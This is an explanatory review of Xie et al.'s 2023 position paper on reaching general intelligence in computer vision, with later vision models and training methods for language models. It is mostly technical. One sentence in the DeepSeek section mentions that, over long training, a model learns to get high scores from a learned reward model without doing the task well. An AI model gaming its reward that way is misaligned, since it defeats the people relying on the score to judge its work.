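# "Towards AGI in Computer Vision: Lessons Learned from GPT" (Xie et al., 2023)

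## The paper, its authors and its reception

Computer vision is the branch of artificial intelligence that extracts information from images and video. In mid-2023 it had no counterpart to GPT, the family of language models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, which can attempt almost any task that a user puts into words. In *Towards AGI in Computer Vision*, Xie, Wei and colleagues (2023) tried to explain why. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, by which they meant an algorithm that can do any intellectual task that humans or other animals can do. They argued that the field's next goal should be unification, with one model that takes all requests in the same form instead of a separate system for each task. They thought vision was still far from this because it has no environment to learn from, whereas language models already learn in a world of text. They found the usual explanation,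 that pictures are more complex than sentences, insufficient. They proposed placing a model in large interactive worlds, training it to predict what it will see after its own actions, and then teaching it to follow instructions.

Lingxi Xie and Qi Tian wrote the paper with five colleagues at Huawei: Kaifeng Bi, Jianlong Chang, Xiaotao Gu, Longhui Wei and Xiaopeng Zhang. Xie has published in both fields the paper compares, natural language processing and computer vision. Xie's 2024 papers in dblp, a computer science bibliography, include QA-LoRA, a method for adapting large language models with limited computing resources, and VMamba, a new network design for processing images. Gu, Zhang and Tian were among the co-authors of QA-LoRA.

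*Towards AGI in Computer Vision* is dated 6 June 2023 and was posted on 14 June to arXiv, a repository where researchers can share papers before peer review. No journal or conference seems to have published it since, and Xiaopeng Zhang's homepage still listed it as a preprint in July 2026. Two Chinese-language searches for essays by Xie on Zhihu, a question-and-answer site, found none.

"Towards AGI in Computer Vision" is a position paper, for which Xie and colleagues trained no model and ran no experiment. They include sample conversations with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, to illustrate how many kinds of request a single chat system can take. In one of them GPT-4 gets a logic puzzle wrong, and the authors point out the mistake. They label their closing comments as personal opinion. The paper's case therefore rests on reasoning and an analogy with language, and most of the evidence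 for or against it has to come from other people's work.

### The basic vision tasks

Given a photograph of a street with a dog and two bicycles, a model doing classification returns one label for the whole picture, such as "dog". In detection, it returns a labeled rectangle for the dog and one for each bicycle. In segmentation, it marks which pixels belong to the dog, which to the bicycles and which to the road. In captioning, it writes a sentence about the scene.

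Researchers built separate data sets and scoring methods for these tasks. The Chinese survey *Research status and development trends of vision foundation models* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2025) describes the main ones. The standard version of ImageNet, the usual test of classification, has about 1.3 million labelled images in roughly 1,000 categories. The usual score is the share of images for which the model's first guess is right. COCO, used for detection, has more than 320,000 images of everyday scenes and covers 80 kinds of object. A model earns credit for a detection only if its rectangle overlaps closely enough with the one a person drew. ADE20K, used for segmentation, has more than 150 categories, and its score measures how well the predicted regions match the true ones. Flickr30k has about 31,000 photographs, each with five written descriptions.

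The main technical reason for separate models was that their outputs differ in form. A classifier's final layer produces one number per category, so it cannot output a rectangle, let alone an unknown number of them. A detector therefore needs different final layers and a different measure of error for training. Commercial use required still more models. Zhang and colleagues explain that a company selling video security, for example, encounters many rare, narrow situations, each with few example images, and its developers have to train, install and maintain a model for every one.

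By 2023 the field had a partial solution, which was to do the most computationally demanding part of the training once and reuse the result for many tasks. One example is EVA, a network with 1.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Its developers hid parts of 29.6 million unlabelled images and trained the network to fill in features of the missing parts, which another model had computed from the full image. In the survey's comparison, EVA reaches 89.7% on ImageNet and has some of the highest scores on COCO and ADE20K. But these scores come from separately adapted versions, each with its own final layers and its own training on labelled examples, so a user could not give EVA a photograph and ask for whichever output they wanted.

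### How GPT was trained

Language research, too, once used separate models for tasks such as translation, summarization and judging whether a film review was favourable. GPT ended most of this separation through two stages of training, which Xie and colleagues took as their pattern for vision.

The first stage is pre-training. OpenAI gave the model a very large body of text, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and trained it to predict each token from the ones before it. For a text of T tokens, training adjusts the parameters to make this sum as large as possible:

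log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the correct next token. Doing well at this objective takes broad knowledge, even though it looks narrow. A model that can continue "The French word for cheese is" has learned a little translation, and one that can finish a worked sum has learned some arithmetic. The method also worked better with larger models. OpenAI increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion in GPT-2 to 175 billion in GPT-3, and the larger model could pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no further training.

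A pre-trained model only continues text, however, so it may follow a question with another question. The second stage, instruction fine-tuning, trains the model to answer, using requests and good replies written by people. For ChatGPT, OpenAI also had people compare the model's replies, then trained it further to make the preferred kind more likely.

After both stages, the wording of a request is enough to select the task. Translation, summarization and classification all take text as input and produce text as output, so none of them needs its own final layer. EVA had an equivalent of the first stage but not the second. It is unclear whether a second stage could have worked for EVA, since rectangles and pixel masks are not sentences. By 2023 several groups had tried to get around this difficulty, and Xie and colleagues sorted the attempts into five routes.

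### Reception

The fullest published response seems to be a short passage in *Review of Large Vision Models and Visual Prompt Engineering*, which appeared in July 2023, within weeks of the paper. The review covers visual prompts, the clicks, boxes or words used to instruct a vision model. Its section on the obstacles to AGI in vision follows the paper closely. According to the review, progress towards AGI depends on interacting with an environment and maximising reward, and language has such an environment in dialogue, but vision has none. Training in the real world is costly and risky, and agents trained in a virtual world may not cope with the real one. The review also repeats three contrasts the paper draws between images and text: an image carries less meaning for its size, images from different sources vary more, and a viewer can always examine an image at a finer level of detail.

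*Review of Large Vision Models and Visual Prompt Engineering* agrees with these points but adds no evidence for them. Alongside the paper, it cites two much older works from robotics, Hans Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988) and Rodney Brooks's essay *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990). Brooks argued in his essay that intelligence has to grow out of contact with the physical world. The general idea was therefore more than thirty years old, and Xie's group added the comparison with GPT and a training plan modelled on it. The review also favours a somewhat different direction. It endorses generative pre-training followed by instruction fine-tuning, but the interaction it describes is largely an exchange of words and images between people and machines, whereas Xie's group makes the more demanding proposal of an agent that moves through a world and sees the consequences.

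There is little other evidence of uptake. In October 2025, the page for *Towards AGI in Computer Vision* on Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and data, listed no linked models, data sets or collections. This is only weak evidence that the paper had little influence, because a position paper gives others no software to build on.

The survey by Zhang and colleagues is more telling, since one would expect a long Chinese review of general-purpose vision models to discuss the paper. It cites three technical papers that Xie co-authored, but not this one. Zhang and colleagues still agree with the paper's diagnosis that prompts have brought nearly all language tasks under one method, while vision is some way from that. They add that vision has no reliable equivalent of the scaling laws that language researchers use to predict how much a model will gain from more data. They also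 consider the standard tests outdated, because these measure recognition within a fixed list of categories. For future work they suggest better tests, closer ties between vision and language, wider coverage of tasks, better data and smaller models, but not interactive environments. By the time of that survey, then, researchers could share the paper's goal of unification without feeling that they needed its explanation for the delay.

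Huang Tiejun of Peking University, who co-wrote the survey, has come much closer to that explanation elsewhere. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang et al., 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), quotes him as describing language models as "static emergence based on big data". Embodied intelligence, by contrast, develops new abilities by interacting with its surroundings. Huang is one of several senior scientists in the brief who doubt that language models alone will lead to general AI. Tang Jie, founder of the model developer Zhipu, wants models to be "embodied in the world". Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, says that enlarging existing models cannot produce general AI.

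Hannas and colleagues also searched for research papers by Chinese authors from 2021 onwards. They reviewed 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of work on the weaknesses that keep language models from being general. Xie's paper is not among the 24 and would have fitted poorly, because Xie's group present GPT as the success that vision should learn from and try to explain a weakness in vision. Still, their recommendation, learning by acting, is close to Huang and Tang's. They differ mainly over text, since Huang sees a language model as the product of static data, while Xie's group held that language models had already found an environment to learn from. Their whole comparison with vision depends on that claim.

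Researchers were still asking the question in August 2026, when *Visual General Intelligence* (Kataoka, Fukuhara et al., 2026) considered whether learning from visual experience could lead to AGI, again with GPT as the point of comparison. This white paper grew out of a workshop at CVPR, one of the main computer vision conferences, and its 21 contributors come from universities and companies including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It does not cite Xie et al., so the overlap suggests that the problem has persisted rather than that the earlier paper influenced the later one.

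Their answers differ. Robert Geirhos of Google DeepMind agrees that vision still lacks the common framework that language models gave to language research, but expects video generators trained on web-scale data to supply it. Geirhos reasons that generating a scene is a harder training task than classifying one. A classifier can learn to label an image "cow" because it contains grass, but a model that generates the scene must get the cow right as well. Geirhos points to Veo 3, a Google video model that can find edges, segment objects and solve simple mazes without being trained for any of those tasks. Yuki Asano of the University of Technology Nuremberg objects that such models learn from recordings that people have already collected, cut up and shuffled. Asano wants a system that keeps learning from its own stream of experience, which is closer to what Xie's group had in mind, although Asano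 emphasizes continuous learning more than action. If Geirhos is right, recorded video alone is enough to unify vision, and the lack of an environment was not the main obstacle.

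## Earlier attempts to unify vision tasks, and what came of them

Xie and colleagues saw promise in all five routes towards a single vision system but raised objections to each. Nearly all work on these routes used passive data, meaning images, video or text recorded beforehand, which the model's actions cannot change. Several models from 2025 and 2026 also learned from passive data and cover far more tasks than anything available when the paper appeared.

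### The five routes

Open-world recognition describes categories in words, so a model isn't limited to a fixed list. The best-known example is OpenAI's CLIP, which has one network for images and another for text, trained together on captioned pictures so that a picture and its caption produce similar lists of numbers. To classify a new picture, a user writes a description of each candidate, such as "a photo of a cat" or "a photo of a Siberian husky", and CLIP picks the closest match. Xie and colleagues doubted that CLIP recognises new concepts, since its training captions may already have included them. They also objected that words are clumsy for picking out one object among many of the same kind. In a photograph of a crowd, marking a point on the image identifies a person more easily than writing a sentence about a black jacket and a yellow car.

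Meta released the Segment Anything project in April 2023. Its model, SAM, takes a point, an outline or some text and returns a few candidate masks (sets of pixels), each with a score. Meta trained it on about 10 million images, and other researchers soon applied it to medical scans, camouflaged objects and tracking. Xie and colleagues found that colour edges could mislead SAM, which might, for example, separate an arm from the body where the sleeve ends. They also suspected that SAM had specialised so heavily in outlining objects that it had become weak at classifying them.

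A third group of researchers looked for one form of output that would suit every task, which Xie and colleagues call generalised visual encoding. Pix2seq, a Google model, uses text. It outputs each detected object as a short string of tokens, four for the corners of the rectangle around it and one for its category. Painter outputs every answer as a picture. For segmentation it fills regions with colours, and for depth estimation it shades each pixel by its distance. The user gives Painter a photograph with its finished answer, and Painter performs the same task on a new photograph.

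Xie and colleagues questioned whether these attempts to unify vision tasks went much beyond multi-task learning, an older technique that trains one network on several tasks and combines their error measures. They argued that vision tasks are mostly separate, with nothing halfway between segmentation and tracking, so training on them together might achieve little more than training on them one at a time.

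Other systems leave the planning to a language model. In ViperGPT, a GPT model turns a question into a short program that calls vision tools. To check whether a street has more dogs than bicycles, the program could run a detector for each, count the results and compare them. This helps with logic but doesn't improve the detector, so the answer can still be wrong if the detector misses a small or half-hidden dog.

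Multimodal dialogue systems such as LLaVA and MiniGPT-4 connect an image network to a language model so that a user can discuss a picture over several turns. Their developers produced much of the training data by giving a GPT model written descriptions of images and asking it to write questions and answers. Because the dialogue is entirely in words, Xie and colleagues expected these systems to have the same trouble singling out objects as CLIP, and hoped that richer kinds of query would help.

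Xie et al. concluded that the field was still far from an algorithm for a wide range of real-world tasks, "in particular when interaction is needed". Researchers can now use later models to test the claim about the range of tasks separately from the claim about interaction.

### Prompting models that learned from recordings

Six months after the paper, Bai, Geng and colleagues copied GPT's pre-training without using any text (*Sequential Modeling Enables Scalable Learning for Large Vision Models*, 2023). They converted each image into 256 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 8,192, and joined up to 16 images into a "visual sentence". A sentence might hold 16 video frames, or eight photographs each followed by its depth map. They then trained a network, the Large Vision Model, to predict the next token. The training data contained 1.64 billion images, or 420 billion tokens, and the largest version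 of the model had 3 billion parameters.

Users show the model built by Bai and colleagues what to do by giving it examples. For instance, if they give it seven photographs, each paired with a drawing of its edges, and then an eighth photograph, it draws the edges of the eighth. On separating objects from their background, the model scored between 48 and 51 out of 100, while the best earlier model prompted by example scored between 24 and 30. It also located 81.2% of key points on objects in a data set it had not trained on, compared with 78.6% for a specialised model. Larger versions did better on all four tasks used to test the effect of size.

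On most tasks, though, the Large Vision Model performed worse than specialised systems, and its failures show that picture prompts can be ambiguous. Given examples meant to show counting, it treated the task as style transfer and drew a pear-shaped apple. Bai and colleagues point out that example images often fit several possible tasks, more so than words do. Language is good at specifying what to do with an object, even if it may be poor at singling one out.

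*Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners* (Wiedemer, Li et al., 2025) tested Google's video generator Veo 3 on visual tasks without training it further. Veo 3 received an image as the first frame and a written instruction, such as to turn all edges into black outlines, and generated an eight-second video. The study examined 18,384 videos, trying 62 tasks informally and measuring performance on seven. In the best of ten attempts, Veo 3 scored 0.77 on edge detection, where the best specialised model scores 0.90. On 50 easy images with one to three large objects, its segmentation reached an overlap of 0.74 with the correct regions, lower than that of the specialised model SAM 2. It solved 78% of small mazes within ten attempts, while Veo 2, released a few months earlier, solved 14%.

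The scores for edges and segmentation are generous because Wiedemer and colleagues counted the best frame of each video, and a user without the correct answer would not know which frame that was. Wording also mattered a great deal. On one test of completing symmetrical patterns, the best prompt beat the worst by 64 percentage points. Google's service also uses a language model to rewrite requests before they reach Veo, and Wiedemer and colleagues think this language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. For mazes, symmetry and robot navigation, they checked that Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, could not reliably find the solutions from the image alone.

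Veo 3 therefore had some ability at a very wide range of tasks but could not reliably deliver the answers. Wiedemer and colleagues compare it to a language model that has been pre-trained but not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions. In 2026 several groups added instruction fine-tuning to image and video generators.

### Painting and writing the answers

In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) further trained Nano Banana Pro, Google's image generator, on its usual data mixed with a small share of vision tasks. The resulting model, Vision Banana, gives its answers as images. For example, a user can ask it to color a skateboard pure yellow, and a simple program then extracts the skateboard's mask by finding the yellow pixels.

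Depth needs a more careful code, because distances have no upper limit and colour values do. With the settings that Gabeur and colleagues chose, a distance of d metres becomes a number between 0 and 1:

f(d) = 1 − (1 + d/10)⁻²

A point 1 metre away is given the number 0.17, one at 10 metres 0.75 and one at 20 metres 0.89, so nearby distances take up most of the scale. Each number maps to a colour on a path from black to white along the edges of the cube of red, green and blue values. Both steps are reversible, so a program can turn the painted colours back into metres. On four data sets, an average of 92.9% of Vision Banana's depth estimates were close to the true distance, against 91.8% for the specialised Depth Anything 3. Vision Banana did much worse on nuScenes, a set of driving scenes, with 64.3% against 84.0% for another specialised model.

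This is largely Painter's idea, and Gabeur and colleagues acknowledge earlier work that encoded answers as images. The main changes are that words, rather than an example picture, specify the task, and that training starts from a powerful image generator. After the new training, human judges still liked the model's ordinary pictures about as much as Nano Banana Pro's, so it had kept its ability to generate images.

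Painting is an awkward way to report a line of text or the position of a camera. SenseNova-Vision, from the Chinese company SenseTime, combines Painter's approach with pix2seq's. In *Vision as Unified Multimodal Generation*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) started from Bagel, a model that generates both text and images, and converted many public vision data sets into requests and responses. SenseNova-Vision writes rectangles, key points and camera positions as text, and paints masks and depth maps. For a scene with many regions, it first writes a legend of names and colours, then paints the picture to match. On COCO detection, which Vision Banana's tests leave out, it scored 53.7, against 47.1 for Youtu-VL, another general-purpose model. Specialised models remained ahead on several tests of segmentation and 3D geometry.

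The newest of these models is an open imitation of Vision Banana. *Open Vision Banana* (Jadon, Pariza and colleagues, 2026) applies the same approach to FLUX.2 Klein, a much more accessible image generator. The version shown below used 2.1 million public training examples. The paper's comparison also includes SAM 3, the latest version of Segment Anything. All scores are out of 100 and mainly measure how well the masks overlap with the correct ones.

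| What the model has to mark | SAM 3 | Vision Banana | SenseNova-Vision | Open Vision Banana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 categories in street scenes (Cityscapes) | 65.2 | 69.9 | 71.2 | 73.9 |
| An object described in a phrase (RefCOCOg) | 73.4* | 73.8 | 80.3 | 57.4 |
| An object that takes reasoning to identify (ReasonSeg) | 77.0* | 79.3* | 63.2 | 67.1* |
| Every instance of a named thing (SA-Co/Gold) | 54.1 | 47.5* | 30.0* | 37.4* |

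\* With help from a separate language model.

The scores are not strictly comparable. SenseNova-Vision was trained on data related to these tests, and SAM 3 on data made for SA-Co/Gold, while the two Banana models used none of the four tests' training data. Open Vision Banana's result on street scenes comes from painting each image 20 times with different colours and taking a majority vote; a single attempt averages 65.6. A specialised model trained on Cityscapes reaches 84.2, so general models have not overtaken specialised ones everywhere. Still, models that learned only from passive data now handle many of the standard tasks on request, often about as well as specialised systems. This brings them much closer to GPT than Xie and colleagues thought the five routes could get.

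### The objections revisited

Later evidence broadly supports the view of Xie and colleagues that training on vision tasks together brings no reliable gain. In *Video Generation Models are General-Purpose Vision Learners*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one version of GenCeption, a Google DeepMind model built on the open video generator WAN 2.1, on several tasks together and other versions on a single task each. Combined training improved the separation of people from their background, cutting the error on one test from 0.0027 to 0.0010. It made depth estimates worse on one data set, where the average error rose from 13.0% to 15.6%, and made no difference on another. When they added the task of predicting the 3D positions of human joints, which GenCeption outputs as numbers through extra components, combined training made results much worse on that task and also harmed others.

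The larger benefit seems to come from pre-training. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned several networks on the same 7,500 synthetic videos and compared their depth estimates. The small version of WAN, with 1.3 billion parameters, had an average error of 12.2%, while a copy without pre-training hardly learned. VideoMAE V2, a network of 1 billion parameters that had learned by filling in hidden parts of videos, had an error of 15.4%. WAN's lower error supports Robert Geirhos's view that generating scenes is an especially good way to learn about them, though the two networks also differed in their pre-training data.

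Some newer results also challenge the assumption that nothing lies between one vision task and another. Han and colleagues trained SenseNova-Vision to locate written words and to paint masks of objects, but never to paint masks of words. The model still marked the word "coke" in a photograph when asked, and it could mark individual letters too. One would expect a GPT-like system to combine skills in this way, but ordinary multi-task learning does not provide this ability. However, Han and colleagues show only selected examples and give no success rate.

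Producing answers as coloured images does not by itself give a model this flexibility. Jadon and colleagues trained one model with a fixed colour for each category, and it scored 53.9 on street scenes. When they asked for different colours, the score fell to 7.1, because the model had memorised the original colours and used them regardless of the request. A model trained with random colours scored 51.0 on new colour assignments.

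SenseNova-Vision better answers the objection about pointing, because it accepts points and boxes drawn on the image. It scores higher than the specialised X-SAM with boxes (73.9 to 70.0) but lower with points (60.9 to 65.4). Han and colleagues also typed a point's coordinates into a request in place of the usual description. The model had not trained on such requests for masks, but in the examples they show, it marked the right object among similar neighbours. This is close to the richer dialogue that Xie and colleagues hoped for.

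SAM's weakness at classification led Meta to redesign it. The new model, SAM 3, takes a phrase or an example image and finds everything that matches (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, *SAM 3*, 2025). A user can type "segment all ripe apples", whereas SAM 2 needed clicks or boxes marking the location (*The SAM2-to-SAM3 Gap in the Segment Anything Model Family*, 2025). SAM 3 doubled the performance of earlier systems on this task but struggles with terms from outside its training domains. A phrase also lets the user specify the arm or the sleeve, which should reduce the trouble with colour edges.

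Open Vision Banana is still worse at naming regions than at outlining them. A single attempt on street scenes scored 65.4, but it would have scored 85.9 if every region the model painted had been labelled correctly. The majority vote recovered less than half of the difference. Jadon and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the model matching colours to the wrong categories, although some of the remaining errors could be failures of recognition.

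The objection to language models with vision tools has held up best. Xie and colleagues argued that planning does little for a system that cannot see well. Jadon and colleagues tested the image generator FLUX.2 Klein on ReasonSeg, where a request might be to mark the place where a pianist should sit, and had a language model rewrite each request as a plain description. The original generator scored only 24.1 with this help. After fine-tuning on vision tasks, it scored 41.2 without the rewriting and 67.9 with it, so planning adds a lot when the system can see well. Switching to a different language model made no difference for a version trained on more data.

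### Tasks that need action

These results are not evidence for or against the second part of the paper's conclusion, that vision systems fail when a task needs interaction. In every test, the researchers choose the image or video, the model returns an answer, and the test ends. The model never has to recover from its own mistake or move to get a better view. Interactive world models, which predict how a scene changes in response to an agent's actions, are a separate line of research.

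Even in the maze test, Veo generates both the maze and the circle that moves through it, so nothing outside the video stops the circle at a wall. Veo 2 made many illegal moves. Wiedemer and colleagues also had Veo 3 simulate a robot's hands handling objects, but they state that they tested no actual robots. Veo 3 failed at some tasks, including showing how to fold laundry and planning how to get a sofa through a small door.

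Speed would be another difficulty. Although GenCeption needs only one pass through its network, compared with the 50 steps WAN normally takes to make a video, its large version processes only 8 frames a second on one of Google's AI chips, while the video it trained on runs at 24 frames a second. Han and colleagues leave both video and interaction with the physical world to future work.

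## The argument that vision lacks an environment to learn from

Xie and colleagues trace vision's trouble with interactive tasks to the way researchers train vision models, and their argument starts from a definition of AGI. An agent observes a series of states, s₁ to s_T, and chooses an action in each. Its policy, a = π(s), is the rule by which it chooses. Every action earns a reward, which is a number, and the goal of AGI is to learn the policy that makes the expected total as large as possible:

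R = r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … + r(s_T, a_T)

For a robot looking for keys, the state could be the view from its camera, the action a movement, and the reward 1 for finding the keys and 0 for every other step.

In image classification, the photograph is the state and the label is the action. The episode ends after this one step (T = 1), so the model's action doesn't affect what it sees next. Xie and colleagues therefore regard classification, detection and segmentation as weakened versions of the full problem.

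### The reward definition

The definition comes from Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin's book *Artificial General Intelligence* (2007) and from *Reward is enough* by Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021). Silver and colleagues offer a hypothesis rather than a definition. They suggest that abilities such as perception and language arise because an agent needs them to earn reward. For example, a squirrel that tries to avoid hunger has to recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead its rivals.

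Xie et al. expect general intelligence only from a very rich environment. AlphaZero, a program that learns a board game by maximising its wins, mastered Go, chess and shogi, but it had to be trained separately for each. It satisfies the formula in their definition as well as any general system would, so the definition has to rely mostly on the richness of the environment to distinguish the two.

Silver and colleagues also explain that a labelled data set leaves out how animals move their eyes or turn their heads to see better, and the time and energy this takes. How much danger an animal faces when it fails to recognise a crocodile depends on whether it is walking or swimming, but the usual accuracy score counts every mistake equally.

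Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, object that intelligent agents have several conflicting goals, which a single number cannot always represent. Suppose a household robot has three plans, with scores for speed and care of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). If its designer combines the two scores using fixed weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme plans always scores at least 5 and the compromise scores 4, so the robot never chooses the compromise. A different formula would solve this case, but some preferences, such as putting one goal strictly ahead of another, may not reduce to a single number. Vamplew and colleagues would therefore give the agent a separate reward for each goal. This would not weaken the case for environments, because separate rewards also need a source.

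*Reward Is Not Enough* describes a problem with using reward to train perception. A camper hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a spider. If reward trained every part of his brain, this bad experience would make his visual system less likely to classify such a shape as a spider next time. Brains avoid this problem by training much of their perception on other signals. Xie and colleagues would also avoid it, because they would train a model to predict what it will see before training it on tasks.

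### Chat as an environment

Xie and colleagues think the most important insight behind GPT was to use chat as an environment. The prompt is the state, the answer is the action and the user's feedback is the reward. Chat works as an environment because people can write any text task as a conversation. In their view, the model memorises what the world of text is like during pre-training and learns to solve problems in it during fine-tuning.

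This is a generous description of how OpenAI trained its models. Xie and colleagues acknowledge later in their paper that the pre-training text stays the same whatever the model does. GPT therefore acquired its broad knowledge from passive data, and only the training after that could have been interactive.

Even that training involved very little interaction. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked sets of four to nine answers by the model. OpenAI then trained a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score r, so that the scores predict which of two answers a person would prefer:

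P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

An answer that scores one point higher than another should win about 73% of the time. In the final stage, InstructGPT received a random customer's prompt and wrote one response, the reward model scored it, and the episode ended. OpenAI calls this a "bandit environment", after the slot machine, where each pull brings one payout. Each episode therefore had one step (T = 1), as in image classification, and the reward came from a network that imitated contractors, not from users. Each token could count as a separate action, but nothing outside the model reacts until the response is complete.

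Contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, a model of the same size, 85% of the time. Training on feedback clearly matters, but this result is not evidence that longer interaction is valuable.

Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to earn reward), takes the opposite view of GPT from Xie and colleagues, although he co-wrote *Reward is enough*. In *Richard Sutton* (2025), an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he said that language models mimic people and do not work out what to do. Their training data show a situation and what a person did in it. He said that predicting the next token is not a real goal, because "if you predict them, you don't influence them". He also said that an ordinary conversation gives the model no way to tell whether it said the right thing, so it cannot learn from what happens.

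Patel replied that predicting tokens resembles reinforcement learning over a very short period, since the model makes a guess and then sees the true answer. But in *Reward is enough*, an environment responds to the agent's actions, and a fixed text does not, because the next token is the same whatever the model guessed. Sutton is therefore right about pre-training. His claim that language models have no standard of a right answer fits InstructGPT less well, because its reward model supplied one, though that standard reflected only the preferences of 40 contractors.

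Patel also brought up models that solve olympiad mathematics. Sutton granted that these can have a goal, to find the proof, but thought the physical world was different because an agent has to learn the consequences of its actions there by experience. By the time of the interview, this kind of training had become central to language models.

### Learning from answers that a program can check

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a clear example, R1-Zero (DeepSeek-AI, *DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). DeepSeek started with a pre-trained language model and had it write 16 answers to each question. For mathematics, a program compared the final result with the known one; for coding, it ran the model's code against a set of tests. The training method then compared each answer's reward with the others in its group:

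advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, although this stage of training included no worked examples of reasoning.

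DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these questions because, over long training, a model finds ways to get high scores from them without doing the task well. For the same reason, when DeepSeek later trained the full R1 model to be helpful, it used preference scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. User approval, which Xie and colleagues treat as GPT's reward, thus turned out to be harder to learn from at scale than a simple check of the answer.

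R1-Zero also complicates their view of single-step tasks. Researchers often treat this kind of training as one prompt and one response, as *Poly-EPO* (2026) does in its formal description, so again T = 1. A mathematics question with a known answer is a labelled example, much like an ImageNet photograph with its category. But R1-Zero could write thousands of tokens of reasoning before answering, and training reinforced whatever reasoning worked. Its abilities were still narrow, and it did less well at writing and general questions. But if labelled, single-step tasks can teach a language model to reason, T = 1 cannot fully explain vision's difficulties.

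More recent training does have the form that Xie and colleagues described. *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) sets out a typical version:

1. The model receives an instruction and writes a block of code.
2. The environment runs the code and returns the output.
3. The model reads the output and writes another block, and this repeats until it declares the task finished or runs out of turns.
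4. Tests check the final state of the environment, and the model earns 1 if they pass and 0 if they fail.

A model repairing a program can run it, read the error message, change a line and try again. Its actions determine its next input. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) distinguishes this kind of training from training on human preferences by whether an episode has more than one step (T > 1) or only one (T = 1), the same criterion that Xie and colleagues applied to vision.

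*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports such training in search and coding environments, and on model-generated tasks. On a sample of 50 of the generated tasks, an earlier version of V3.2 succeeded at 12%, and the best closed models at no more than 62%. To test whether the skills would transfer, DeepSeek trained one version on the generated tasks alone, and it improved substantially on other tasks.

The claim that language has an environment is therefore more accurate now than it was for GPT-4. A computer that runs code and checks results proved to be the most useful environment, more so than chat with people. It was also easy to set up, because the programming tools already existed. Vision has nothing as convenient for physical tasks.

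But interaction does not guarantee general ability. According to *Interactive Structured Environment Scaling for Large Language Model Agentic Reasoning* (2026), mathematics and coding tasks do not teach a model to look for missing evidence. Games and simulated physical worlds allow exploration, but the skills models learn there often depend on each environment's rules and fail to transfer to general reasoning. Training a vision system in virtual worlds may therefore not make it general.

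### Sampling the world

Xie and colleagues cite the vision scientist David Marr, who argued in the 1970s that a vision system should construct a model of the world and learn by interacting with it. Training in the real world was too costly and simulations were not realistic enough, so researchers mostly sampled the world instead. They collected images, guessed what an agent would need to know, such as where the objects are, and had people label the images with that information. Xie and colleagues call the resulting benchmarks proxy tasks because the benchmarks stand in for general visual ability. They add that even the biggest data sets are orders of magnitude smaller than the real world.

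But language researchers also sampled the world, since a collection of text is a record that people made beforehand. Xie and colleagues themselves list translation among the proxy tasks of language. GPT's pre-training still used sampled text, but without hand-made labels. The nearest equivalent in vision is a generator trained on recorded video, such as Veo 3, rather than an agent in a simulated world.

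Sutton's description of the training data points to a different advantage that text may have. Much text records what people did in a situation. For example, a forum thread contains a question and its answers, and a programmer's log contains an error and its repair. A photograph shows a situation but seldom what anyone did about it. This difference could explain part of the gap between the two fields, even if neither kind of model interacts with anything during pre-training.

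### Whether better scores still help

Xie and colleagues use ImageNet to argue that proxy tasks are no longer useful. They report that the best accuracy rose from under 50% before AlexNet, the neural network that started the deep learning boom in 2012, to over 90% by 2023. Many papers still reported gains of around half a percentage point over a baseline of, say, 85%, and implementation details could matter more than the new idea.

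How much such a gain is worth depends on the task, but large improvements on a proxy task can still be valuable. Suppose a robot has to recognise ten objects correctly in a row, and its errors are independent. With 85% accuracy, it succeeds 0.85¹⁰ = 19.7% of the time. Raising accuracy to 85.5% increases this to only 20.9%, but raising it to 90% increases it to 34.9%.

Interaction could improve the robot's results in the same example. Suppose the robot notices each mistake, perhaps after picking up the wrong object, and gets a second, independent look. Its chance of recognising each object rises from 85% to 97.75%, and its chance of getting all ten right rises to about 80%. Real errors are seldom independent, because an object that is hard to recognise once is often hard the second time. Even so, the ability to recover from errors can help more than several points of accuracy, and ImageNet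 does not measure it.

Xie and colleagues also argue that continuing to improve proxy scores "can drive us away from AGI". They illustrate this with a diagram in which AGI and perfect proxy scores are two points in a space of possible algorithms. The two points lie in roughly the same direction from a weak algorithm, which is far from both, but the directions diverge as the algorithm gets stronger. The diagram depicts their opinion and contains no measurements. Even if it is accurate, a small step towards perfect proxy scores also brings an algorithm closer to AGI as long as the angle between the two directions is less than 90 degrees.

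OpenAI's work on InstructGPT supports the view that proxy tasks make poor training targets for a general system, though its measurements are for language. Classification and question answering, which are easy to score automatically and so common in public data sets, made up only about 18% of what customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of standard language tasks, 78% of the time.

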